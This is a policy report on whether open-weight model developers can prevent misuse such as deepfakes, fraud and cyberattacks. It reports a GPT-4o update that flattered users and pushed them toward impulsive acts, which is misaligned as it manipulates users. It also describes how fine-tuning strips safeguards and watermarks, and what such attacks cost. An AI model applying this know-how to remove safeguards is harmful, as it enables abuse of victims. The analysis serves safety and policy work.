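# Can developers of open-weight generative models keep promises to prevent social harm?

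## What an open-weight release is and what developers promise

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and people can use the model only through the developer's service.

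Most large developers have said publicly that they work to keep their models from causing harm. The developer of a closed model can monitor what users ask for, block some requests and close the accounts of people who persist, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for the copies that other people run. It is therefore unclear what the developer of an open-weight model can promise, and whether it can prevent harm at all or only make harm harder to cause.

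### What a download allows

One example is gpt-oss-120b, which the American company OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has about 117 billion weights, which fit in a file of roughly 65 gigabytes, and training it took 2.1 million hours of processor time. Anyone who downloads the file gets the result of that training for free. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on a device with 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

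*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US Department of Commerce's telecommunications agency, NTIA, examines the effects of such a release. Users can customise the model, for instance by training it further on text in a language it handles badly, which takes far less skill and computing power than building a model from scratch. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank does not have to send its data to anyone. The developer can no longer control or see what users do with the model.

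"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", although people often use the two loosely. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training process, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). Outsiders can therefore alter the model but cannot check how the developer made it, which matters for some of the promises below.

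A safeguard is any measure against the harmful use of a model. Some safeguards are built into the weights, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests, while others are outside them, such as a filter that checks each request before the model receives it. A derivative is a modified copy of a released model, often published by someone other than the developer. Most reasons for making one are innocent. Tampering means changing the weights, or the code around them, so that the safeguards no longer work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes outside filters as trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model, and adds that enough further training can undo the safeguards inside any model.

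### A model that came back and a model that could not

OpenAI has released both open-weight and closed models. On Thursday 24 April 2025 it began to send out an update to GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company's tests had looked good and a small trial group had liked the update, though a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. By Sunday the staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the standing instructions that the model receives, which removed much of the effect, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to do anything, and could not keep the faulty version.

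When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b a little over three months later, it acknowledged the difference in the model card. Determined attackers could retrain the model to get past its refusals, OpenAI wrote, "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". Casper and colleagues, who draw the same contrast between the two models, report that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that stores and distributes models and their derivatives.

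If someone had found a fault in gpt-oss-120b as bad as the one in GPT-4o, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, and Hugging Face could have taken down the old one. Neither step would have changed or removed copies that people had already downloaded. Tse and colleagues note that a fix for an open-weight model works only where the people who built on the model choose to adopt it. Some releases never depended on a hosting platform. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that, as NTIA observed, no single party controls.

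Closed models can still be unsafe, but their developers have a chance to correct problems after release. The GPT-4o fault went undetected in all of OpenAI's tests and reached the public for several days, and people find ways around the safeguards of closed models.

### Who releases weights, and how good the models are

In July 2024, NTIA named Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as developers that had released weights, though not always those of their most advanced models. OpenAI joined them in 2025 with its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. China has since become central to the field. Its developers have embraced open weights, and researchers think this is closing the country's gap with the United States, according to the October 2026 CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack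 oversight*.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. Casper and colleagues put the lag at six to twelve months, relying on estimates from 2024 and 2025. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment with advisers from thirty countries, put it at less than a year and shrinking. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote their framework expressly for open-weight models that "approach or match the current frontier" in areas of risk. The lag depends on the task and on which tests one trusts. Still, if the developer of a closed model withholds an ability because it is dangerous, an open-weight model may soon offer something similar.

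The lag hardly matters for some harms, because causing them does not require the year's best model. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators are the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Which harms, and what would count as preventing them

This report covers harms that people commit against others with the help of a model. One is non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images or videos of real people, such as sexual deepfakes, that someone makes or shares without their consent. Child sexual abuse material is a separate category, and synthetic versions of it can show the likeness of a real child. The report also covers fraud, including phishing messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords, and other deceptive content, such as invented recordings that pass for news. The last category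 is cyberattacks. Biological weapons are outside the report's scope, although much of the developers' own testing concerns them, and evidence about them serves mainly as a comparison.

This report distinguishes prevention from friction. Prevention means making a harmful use impossible, or so difficult or expensive that practically nobody manages it. Friction means added expense, effort, skill or delay, which reduces a harmful use without ruling it out. The difference is one of degree, since severe enough friction amounts to prevention. Casper and colleagues treat all tamper resistance as a matter of degree. They argue that enough retraining defeats any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful retraining sufficiently difficult.

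If one skilled person spends a month removing a safeguard from an open-weight model and then publishes the modified version, others only have to download it. Tse and colleagues make this point about maliciously modified versions in general. How much a safeguard deters people therefore depends on both how hard such versions are to make and how easy they are to find.

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, and NTIA adopted it as the standard for judging open weights. By that standard, releasing a model that people will certainly misuse may still add little harm, if they could have done the same thing with existing tools. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a model, but it does not help a developer keep a promise that nobody will misuse it.

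### Outcome, capability and conduct

Developers make three kinds of statements about safety, each with a different test for whether the developer has kept its word.

An outcome promise is about what will happen in the world. In a transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, listed "preventing users from using our models to generate harmful content" as part of its approach to harmful content. On its own service, the company has filters on requests, classifiers that examine images, human moderators, and the power to disable accounts. For people who have downloaded a model, the only safeguards are whatever the company did to the weights before release and a policy that forbids misuse. The phrase "our models" covers both groups of users, but the company has the means to keep the promise only for customers of its service.

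A capability promise is about what a model can or cannot do. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, measured the result against its own scale of dangerous abilities, and concluded in its model card that the model "did not reach High capability in Biological and Chemical Risk or Cyber risk". That conclusion does not depend on the good behaviour of people who download the model, but it could still turn out false if somebody with better methods got more capability out of the weights than OpenAI did. Of the harms listed above, it covers only cyberattacks, and only capability at the level OpenAI calls High. Fraud and deceptive content are not among the three categories OpenAI tracks, and because the model produces only text, the conclusion has no bearing on sexual images.

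Conduct promises concern what the developer will do. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promises to "Separate depictions/representations of children from adult sexual content in our training datasets", because a model can combine things it has learned separately and so may be able to produce abusive images even if its training data contained none. Stability AI can keep this promise whatever others later do with the weights, but outsiders would find it hard to check because they seldom see the training data. Keeping the promise also would not guarantee that the model never produces abusive images, since someone else can add back what the developer left out by training the model further.

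Some statements can be read either as claims about the model at release or as promises about protection in use. On the day gpt-oss launched, OpenAI told developers that they were getting "the same safety standards as our recent proprietary models". It based this on gpt-oss's comparable performance on internal safety tests, which measured the model as released. A casual reader could easily take the statement to mean that gpt-oss came with the same protection. The model card published that day is more careful, warning that businesses may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's hosted products.

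### What companies signed in 2023 and 2024

Besides making their own statements, many developers have agreed to promises that others drafted. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more, including Nvidia and Stability AI, followed in September, and Apple did in July 2024. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promise to test their models for dangerous uses, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do.

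The commitments do not require companies to keep weights closed. The security commitment covers theft and leaks of "proprietary and unreleased model weights". In the White House's fact sheet for the first seven signatories, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies also agree that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". A company can meet that condition by considering the security risks before deliberately releasing the weights. Where the September text mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful than the company's best existing model, so a company that keeps its strongest model closed and releases the weights of a weaker one may have made no commitment about the weaker one.

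In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI, scored zero.

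Those zeros mean that the search found no adequate public evidence. Companies have reasons not to publish details of their security, and they had not promised to do so. The commitment also covers only unreleased weights, so we can infer almost nothing from a poor score about how a company handles weights that it releases. It matters more for this report that the White House set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments, so the public had to wait for academics to go through the companies' websites.

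In the next round, in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Several of them release weights, including Meta, Mistral AI and Zhipu. The strongest clause, in the UK government's summary, is a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". This conduct promise is demanding for open-weight developers, who have to judge the risks correctly before release because they cannot withdraw a model afterwards, as the developer of a closed model can.

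The signatories also agreed to be open about their approach to safety. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation organisation METR, included twelve companies with a published safety framework in a copy from December 2025, among them Meta and Nvidia. Six signatories had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has since co-written the open-weight framework of November 2026. That framework gives guidance to developers in general, so showing that Z.AI follows it in its own releases would require separate evidence.

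The most specific joint promises deal with child sexual abuse. In April 2024, Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against such abuse, and the organisation All Tech Is Human announced the Safety by Design principles (Thorn, 2024). Nine companies had adopted them by then, including Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The principles cover a model from its training data to its maintenance after release. Signatories are to keep abuse material out of the training data, test whether the model can produce it, assess models before hosting them and work on ways to mark synthetic images. The detailed version includes staged release where the risks are unknown. Meta accepted the principles "to be applied as appropriate", which leaves it some discretion.

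Most of what is known about compliance comes from the companies themselves. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects their reports for the first year. Meta reported that it filters the training data for its whole Llama series, except datasets that people have fully reviewed or that come from platforms with adequate screening of their own. Google described filtering at several stages for its Gemma models, and Mistral AI reported that it had audited all its datasets. Thorn did not verify any of these claims. Earlier, in October 2024, the hosting platform Civitai and the film-effects company Metaphysic each told Thorn that they had made no additional progress since July because they had prioritized other work (Thorn, 2025).

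Stability AI said it would include content provenance, a record that the content came from an AI model, by default "in any image or video that our models output". It does this for images that customers make through its service, but it acknowledged in its transparency report that it had not done so during content generation for the models that people download. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year across all the signatories, puts the adoption of provenance measures in open-source releases at "nearly zero" and adds that the simpler kinds, such as a label in the file's metadata, are too easy to remove.

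## Which controls survive the release of the weights

Stability AI can label the images that its own service produces, but people who run a downloaded model decide whether to label its images. Many other controls have the same weakness, which is the basis of a general argument that developers of open-weight models cannot promise to prevent harm.

### The argument from lost control

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

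1. People who hold the weights can change them, and can change or leave out the software around them.
2. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, and cannot take the copies back.
3. One skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the resulting derivative for everyone else.
4. Therefore the developer cannot guarantee any outcome promise about the model.

Few people dispute that holders can change the weights. They can even weaken the safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on harmless, widely used data eroded a model's safety training, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may end up with one that refuses less. Closed models share some of this weakness, since some developers let customers train a private version through their service. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that researchers have undone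 the safeguards of closed models in this way, and argues that restricting open weights does not address that part of the problem. But Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that the developer of a closed model can detect such an attack and revoke the customer's access.

How much a developer can see of a model's use depends partly on where people run it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes people's own machines, general cloud services, and companies that specialise in running models. By default the developer does not see the requests in any of these places. The specialist companies know which models they run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but anyone who wants to avoid it can run the model on their own machine.

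Derivatives also make the developer's safety tests less informative, as Toh and Jain point out. Those tests cover one version of the model, but other people can produce any number of altered versions that would fail them. Nobody has to test the altered versions before using them.

Some researchers hope to keep some control over models after their weights are released. Tse and colleagues describe early proposals to encrypt the weights so that a model can be run or modified only after an authorised decryption step, and Gomes proposes building checks into the chips that run models. Nobody has yet demonstrated the encryption approach on a frontier model. A model that runs only with someone's permission would also no longer be open-weight as this report uses the term.

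If the premises hold, the conclusion follows, but it is only about guarantees. A promise that nobody will use a model for sexual deepfakes fails as soon as one person does. We cannot infer from the argument whether ten people will do it or ten thousand. That depends on how much effort misuse takes, how many people are willing to make the effort, and whether somebody soon offers them an easier way.

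People who accept the same premises can therefore recommend different things. Toh and Jain conclude that nobody should publish the weights of the most capable models, and that identified users should get supervised access instead. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no defence is perfect, but argues that what developers and hosting platforms do will substantially affect how easily people can make sexual deepfakes.

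### What happens to each control

| Control | Does it survive a download? | What the developer still gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters outside the model | Only if the user keeps them | Fewer accidents, some deterrence of unskilled users |
| Refusal training | Yes, until someone retrains the model | Friction, which may be slight |
| Monitoring of use | No | Indirect signs, such as published derivatives |
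| Account bans | No | Bans on the developer's own service |
| Updates | Only if the user installs them | Protection for users who cooperate |
| Labels added by outside software | Only if the user keeps them | Labelled output from users who cooperate |
| Watermarks in the weights | Partly | Some ability to trace output, which fades as people modify the model |
| Data filtering | Yes, until someone teaches the model what it lacks | Friction, and for some subjects a good deal of it |

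Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a separate filter for sexual images. According to Kamachee and colleagues, anyone who downloaded the system could trivially disable it. Tse and colleagues still see some use in releasing filters with the weights, because they help prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers a starting point for their own protections. A school that wants a safe homework tutor will probably keep the filter, but somebody who downloads a model to make abusive images will disable it.

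Refusal training changes the weights, so every copy includes it. A person who wants to remove it has to do some work or find somebody who has already done it. The next section reports experiments that measure how much work it takes.

Monitoring and account bans do not survive at all, since someone banned from ChatGPT can switch to a downloaded model. As indirect substitutes, Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look for patterns of abuse on similar hosted models, examine published derivatives and share incident reports with one another. Researchers are also working on ways to trace a derivative to its original model, though people can defeat these with some effort. Such signals may alert a developer to a new kind of misuse, but they do not show what individual users are doing.

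Updates protect only the people who install them. A flaw in a widely used open-weight model can therefore persist in many products built on it, and a fraudster has no reason to replace a helpful model with one that refuses.

Data filtering has an advantage over the other controls because nobody can restore an ability the model never acquired. Anyone who wants that ability has to train the model further first. Filtering therefore makes the ability harder to use, as refusal training does, and the value of both depends on how much harder they make it.

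How well filtering training data works seems to depend on what is removed. In a review of recent work, Casper and colleagues found that filtering held up best when developers removed material on a whole scientific or technical field. Several teams used this approach to greatly reduce what models knew about biological threats. Filtering did not give lasting protection against a general tendency, such as toxic language, or when it targeted a narrow scientific topic, and one attempt had little effect on gpt-oss. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

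This evidence is only partly encouraging for the harms in this report. Developers of image generators can try to leave sexual material out of the training data. Filtering is harder for cyberattacks. Attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two. There may be nothing to filter for fraud, since a good phishing message takes little more than the ability to write a plausible business email. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone includes it in the request.

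### Labels and watermarks

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, not a label in the file's metadata. People do not notice it, but a detector can find it.

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and software then picks one. In one common kind of watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest, and the software tilts its choice towards the favoured list. The text reads normally, but somebody with the key can count the favoured tokens and find more of them than chance would produce. This works well for a closed model, but someone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks the tokens and can remove the tilt.

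A developer can try to get round this by putting the watermark into the weights. One way is to train the model to imitate a watermarked one, so that its probabilities tilt towards the favoured words. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested this method and several others on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, Meta's language model. They set the detector to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. With the imitation method, it caught 99% of texts from the unaltered model, and at least 98% after they compressed the model, as people do to run it on smaller machines.

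Further training did much more damage. When the researchers adjusted all the weights in a short training run on general web text, the detector caught 35% of the texts, and after a run five times as long it caught 22%. After a short run on mathematics, it still caught 75%. No method they tested scored above 48% after the short run on web text, and they concluded that none was durable enough.

In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) have since made some progress on watermarks that survive merging, in which people blend the weights of two or more models to combine their abilities. People have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, so a watermark that merging removes will often be lost by accident. During training, the researchers repeatedly blended the watermarked model with the unmarked original and adjusted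 the weights so that the blend would keep the watermark. For one common type of merging, this raised the detection rate by an average of 25 percentage points, and by as much as 51.

Ordinary specialist training still made the watermark harder to detect. With a stricter detector, which allowed false alarms on only 1% of unmarked texts, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% on texts in the specialist subject and 28–40% on other texts. In both studies the researchers mainly imitated changes that innocent users make. Someone who wants to destroy a watermark can choose the changes that harm it most, so these figures are probably too optimistic for deliberate misuse. They also cover only text, although Tse and colleagues warn that people can also strip marks from the weights of image, audio and video models.

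A watermark that lasted would still not prevent misuse. As Gomes says, it can link content to its source, making its producer less anonymous. That could help a newsroom check a recording of a politician. It does much less for the person shown in a sexual deepfake, who is harmed whether or not the image is labeled. A missing watermark also proves very little, because the maker may have used a model that doesn't add one.

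Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, nevertheless requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output so that machines can recognise it, and those who use such systems to make deepfakes must say so, with some exceptions. A voluntary code sets out ways to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*.

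The EU's AI transparency code of practice leaves the difficulty with open weights largely unresolved. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports that the code recommends combining several kinds of marking, because no single technique meets the law's requirements for effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. Developers who supply only a model may sign the code, though the marking duty does not bind them directly. A company that builds a system on someone else's model may rely on marks built into that model but remains responsible for compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

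An early draft addressed open-weight developers more directly, suggesting that they encode marks in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. This would help honest downstream businesses if the mark survived their changes to the model. It would do little about someone who runs a model at home to deceive people, because that person is unlikely to preserve a watermark to comply with a code of practice.

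### Who can remove a safeguard, and who only has to find a derivative

How much friction a safeguard creates depends on who is trying to get past it. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users do not change the weights and depend on what other people have published.
- Skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine with public tools.
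- Professional teams can retrain a model fully and build larger systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to those of a model's developer.

A safeguard that stops ordinary users may hardly slow a professional team. Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between the tiers more important than any single tier, because the higher tiers can supply ordinary users with derivatives. A developer who releases the weights exposes the model to all four tiers at once and cannot exclude any of them.

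Model size also matters, because the largest open-weight models need so much hardware that few people can run them, let alone retrain them. Tse and colleagues expect the added risk from these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Image generators need far less hardware. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that many prominent ones could run on an iPhone or a MacBook.

An example with invented numbers shows how much one published derivative can matter. Suppose 10,000 casual users and 500 skilled users are tempted to make sexual deepfakes with a new image model, which the developer can release with or without safeguards.

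| Situation (invented numbers) | Casual users who go ahead | Skilled users who go ahead | Total | Fall from 2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 2,000 (20%) | 300 (60%) | 2,300 | |
| Safeguards, no derivative within easy reach | 200 (2%) | 250 (50%) | 450 | 80% |
| Safeguards, derivative easy to find | 1,500 (15%) | 300 (60%) | 1,800 | 22% |

At first the safeguards work well, almost entirely by deterring casual users, who make up 1,800 of the 1,850 people who give up. Then one skilled user publishes a derivative that is easy to find, and another 1,350 people go ahead, 1,300 of them casual users. The safeguards in the original model are still as hard to remove as they were before.

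The reason is that people can choose how to get what they want. They can remove the safeguards themselves, look for a derivative or use some other tool, and most will do whatever is easiest:

effort needed = the smallest of (effort to remove the safeguards, effort to find a derivative, effort to use another tool)

Few casual users could remove the safeguards themselves, but they only need to find a derivative with the safeguards already removed, or another tool if that is easier. Once they can find a derivative with a quick search, doubling the work of removing a safeguard makes no difference to them. Stronger safeguards may still help indirectly, by delaying the first derivative or making it worse than the original. After that, much depends on the platforms that host derivatives, and on whether people upload them again after a platform takes them down, which a later section covers.

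The example counts users, but their number is a poor measure of some harms. One competent fraudster may cheat more victims than a hundred beginners. With cyberattacks, the 250 skilled users whom the safeguards failed to stop might do nearly all the damage, in which case having 80% fewer users would reduce harm by much less than 80%.

### Whether safeguards matter when unsafe models already exist

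Safeguards on a new model seem to accomplish nothing if another tool is already easy to use. Models without effective safeguards are already available and nobody can recall them, so a safer new model may just send people to an older one. Kapoor and colleagues accept the factual part of this objection for intimate imagery, writing that people will go on misusing models already released even if future ones have robust safeguards.

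Kapoor and colleagues propose judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what would exist without them. An analyst first identifies a threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open-weight models. The analyst then looks for evidence that the models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend itself against the addition, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to child sexual abuse material. They found six of the analyses incomplete because they did not show, on their own, that open weights increased the risk, though they did not say the six were wrong.

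They made two preliminary assessments of their own, with very different results. They judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models this way. They made that judgement in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the low rating needs reassessing before anyone relies on it.

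The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable for altered intimate images, even though people had used Photoshop to make them for years. Photoshop takes skill, but once somebody has adapted an open-weight image model to make sexual images of a particular person, people with no expertise can use that derivative. The researchers thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models, but that acting against derivatives made for abuse was both feasible and justified.

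So how much a new model adds to a harm that was already possible depends on who could cause it before and how difficult it was. How much the model's safeguards can prevent also depends on what people could already do. If a new video model produces more convincing results than the unsafe models already in circulation, or runs on cheaper machines, its safeguards can keep that improvement from many of the people who would abuse it. Safeguards on a model that offers those people nothing new will probably prevent little.

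Kamachee and colleagues call the objection the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They point out that many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are minors with little technical skill, so a modest obstacle may stop them. They also draw a comparison with online piracy, which a later section examines. They say safeguards also prevent some accidental harm, keep abusive uses from becoming normal and make it easier for the law to single out people who deliberately evade them. All of this is plausible, but the researchers do not measure these effects, which could be much larger for some harms than for others.

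They also argue that early choices have lasting effects. Their example is LAION-5B, a large public collection of training images released in March 2022. In December 2023 a researcher found that it contained child sexual abuse material, and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, including versions of Stable Diffusion that people still use. This is a good reason to take care with the next release, but it also supports part of the objection, because it shows that the results of a careless release stay in use for a long time.

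Gomes raises a related worry that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, people may turn to foreign providers or informal channels that are even harder to monitor. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both examples show people evading restrictions, but neither concerns people who use open-weight models to harm others. They give more reason to doubt a ban on releasing weights than to doubt the safeguards in released models.

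Excusing each release by pointing to earlier ones has a further problem. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each release looks acceptable by itself. Suppose, again with an invented number, that each of ten releases makes a certain kind of abuse 5% more common than it was just before. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet together the releases would increase the abuse by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A developer who compares a new model only with the latest one will miss this. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what they can safely release.

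## Experiments on safeguards built into the model

Refusal training and data filtering both remain in a model after it is downloaded, so their value depends on how much work it takes to undo them. Researchers measure this by training a protected model further on the forbidden subject, as an attacker would, and recording how long the unwanted ability takes to appear. They usually count this in steps, in each of which the training software runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors.

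According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have consistently undone safeguards that developers added after a model's main training, cheaply and within a few hundred fine-tuning steps. The effects of filtering the training data lasted far longer in some experiments, but filtering made almost no difference in others. Much of this variation comes from which subject the developers filtered out and how thoroughly they did it.

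### How filtering works

A language model learns by predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. Whatever helps the prediction leaves a trace in the weights, including facts that the developer would rather leave out. Filtering takes place before that can happen:

1. The developers decide what the model should not learn. They collect texts that teach it, along with harmless texts on neighbouring subjects.
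2. They use these examples to build a classifier, a small model that scores any document by how likely it is to belong to the unwanted subject.
3. They run the classifier over the whole collection and remove every document above a chosen score.
4. They train the main model from scratch on what is left.
5. They test it on the unwanted subject, and also on the neighbouring subjects that it should still know.

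The cut-off score is hard to choose because the filter removes useful science if the score is too low and lets dangerous text through if it is too high. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may discover a bad choice only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases from the training data and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as a related subject worth keeping. For the same loss of medical ability, this reduced ability in biology less than removing whole documents did. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the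 figure was about one thirtieth. Both figures measure how much knowledge filtering kept out of the model, not how hard it is to put that knowledge back.

### Why a missing ability is harder to restore

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites research from 2023 which found that further training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them. An attacker therefore only has to remove the wrapper, which often takes little training. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to find texts that teach it and train the model on them.

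Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models further on medical text, alongside a model that had learned medicine normally and then gone through "unlearning", a procedure meant to erase knowledge. The unlearned model started out much worse at medical text than the filtered ones, but it improved steeply almost as soon as the further training began, while the filtered models improved gradually. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained without medical words and phrases needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned one to catch up with an unfiltered model. Removing whole documents gave an advantage of only 1.5 times, so filtering is not automatically durable.

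### A model kept ignorant of one part of biology

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran the most thorough published test on a language model. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, aiming for models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with a public set of exam questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

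Their filter had two stages. The first was a list of keywords drawn from 24,453 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of these keywords, about 92% of the main collection, passed without further checks. The second stage was a classifier that checked the rest and selected which to remove. The team estimated that the classifier used 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model, because it processed such a small share of the documents.

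The filtering for the tested models relied more on keywords than this description suggests. For the main phase of training, the researchers removed every document that the keyword list caught, or 8.4% of the total. For the short final phase, they did the same in one version. In another, they kept the caught documents that the classifier judged harmless, which cut the share removed in that phase from about 9% to 5%. The models' ignorance therefore came largely from a crude filter that also removed a good deal of ordinary science.

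Even so, the researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. On the biology targeted by the filter, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers then trained the models further on two passes through the scientific documents behind the keyword list, for a total of about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and held out more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. The 10,000-step attack was the longest the team tried, so the experiment did not measure a breaking point.

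The filtered models also did not regain the forbidden knowledge when the researchers trained them further on Wikipedia text, which was not meant to undo the filtering. The competing safeguards, added after the initial training, quickly stopped working after the same further training.

The protection failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions that a layperson could answer easily with a particular scientific abstract at hand. Given the abstract, the filtered models performed well. One competing safeguard, which scrambles how a model processes the subject, prevented the models from using the abstract this way. But every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the text.

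How much this weakness matters depends on what the user can find. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone who can search for the dangerous text could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker for a model that can search, compare and summarise hundreds of sources on its own. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and models that know a field may have the same advantage, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

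### What the steps cost

Ten thousand steps sounds like a great deal of work. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, worked out a price for the Deep Ignorance attack. One full run takes close to ten hours on a single high-end processor, or about $50 at a rental price of $5 an hour. They treat this as the price of recovering the lost ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe the same 10,000 steps as a period of resistance. At that rate, the costs are as follows:

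| How long a safeguard holds | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 6 minutes | $0.50 |
| 500 steps | 30 minutes | $2.50 |
| 10,000 steps | 10 hours | $50 |

An attacker who divides the training among many processors finishes sooner for roughly the same money, so hours can become minutes. Larger models cost more to train further, but for a model of this size, making a safeguard last a hundred times as long adds less than $50 to the attacker's bill. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run 100 training steps almost certainly has what they need to run thousands more.

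They expect training data to be the main obstacle. The exam questions and documents they used had cost their creators over $200,000, and they infer that a good dataset for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Maiwald and colleagues say that their $50 estimate assumes suitable data is already available.

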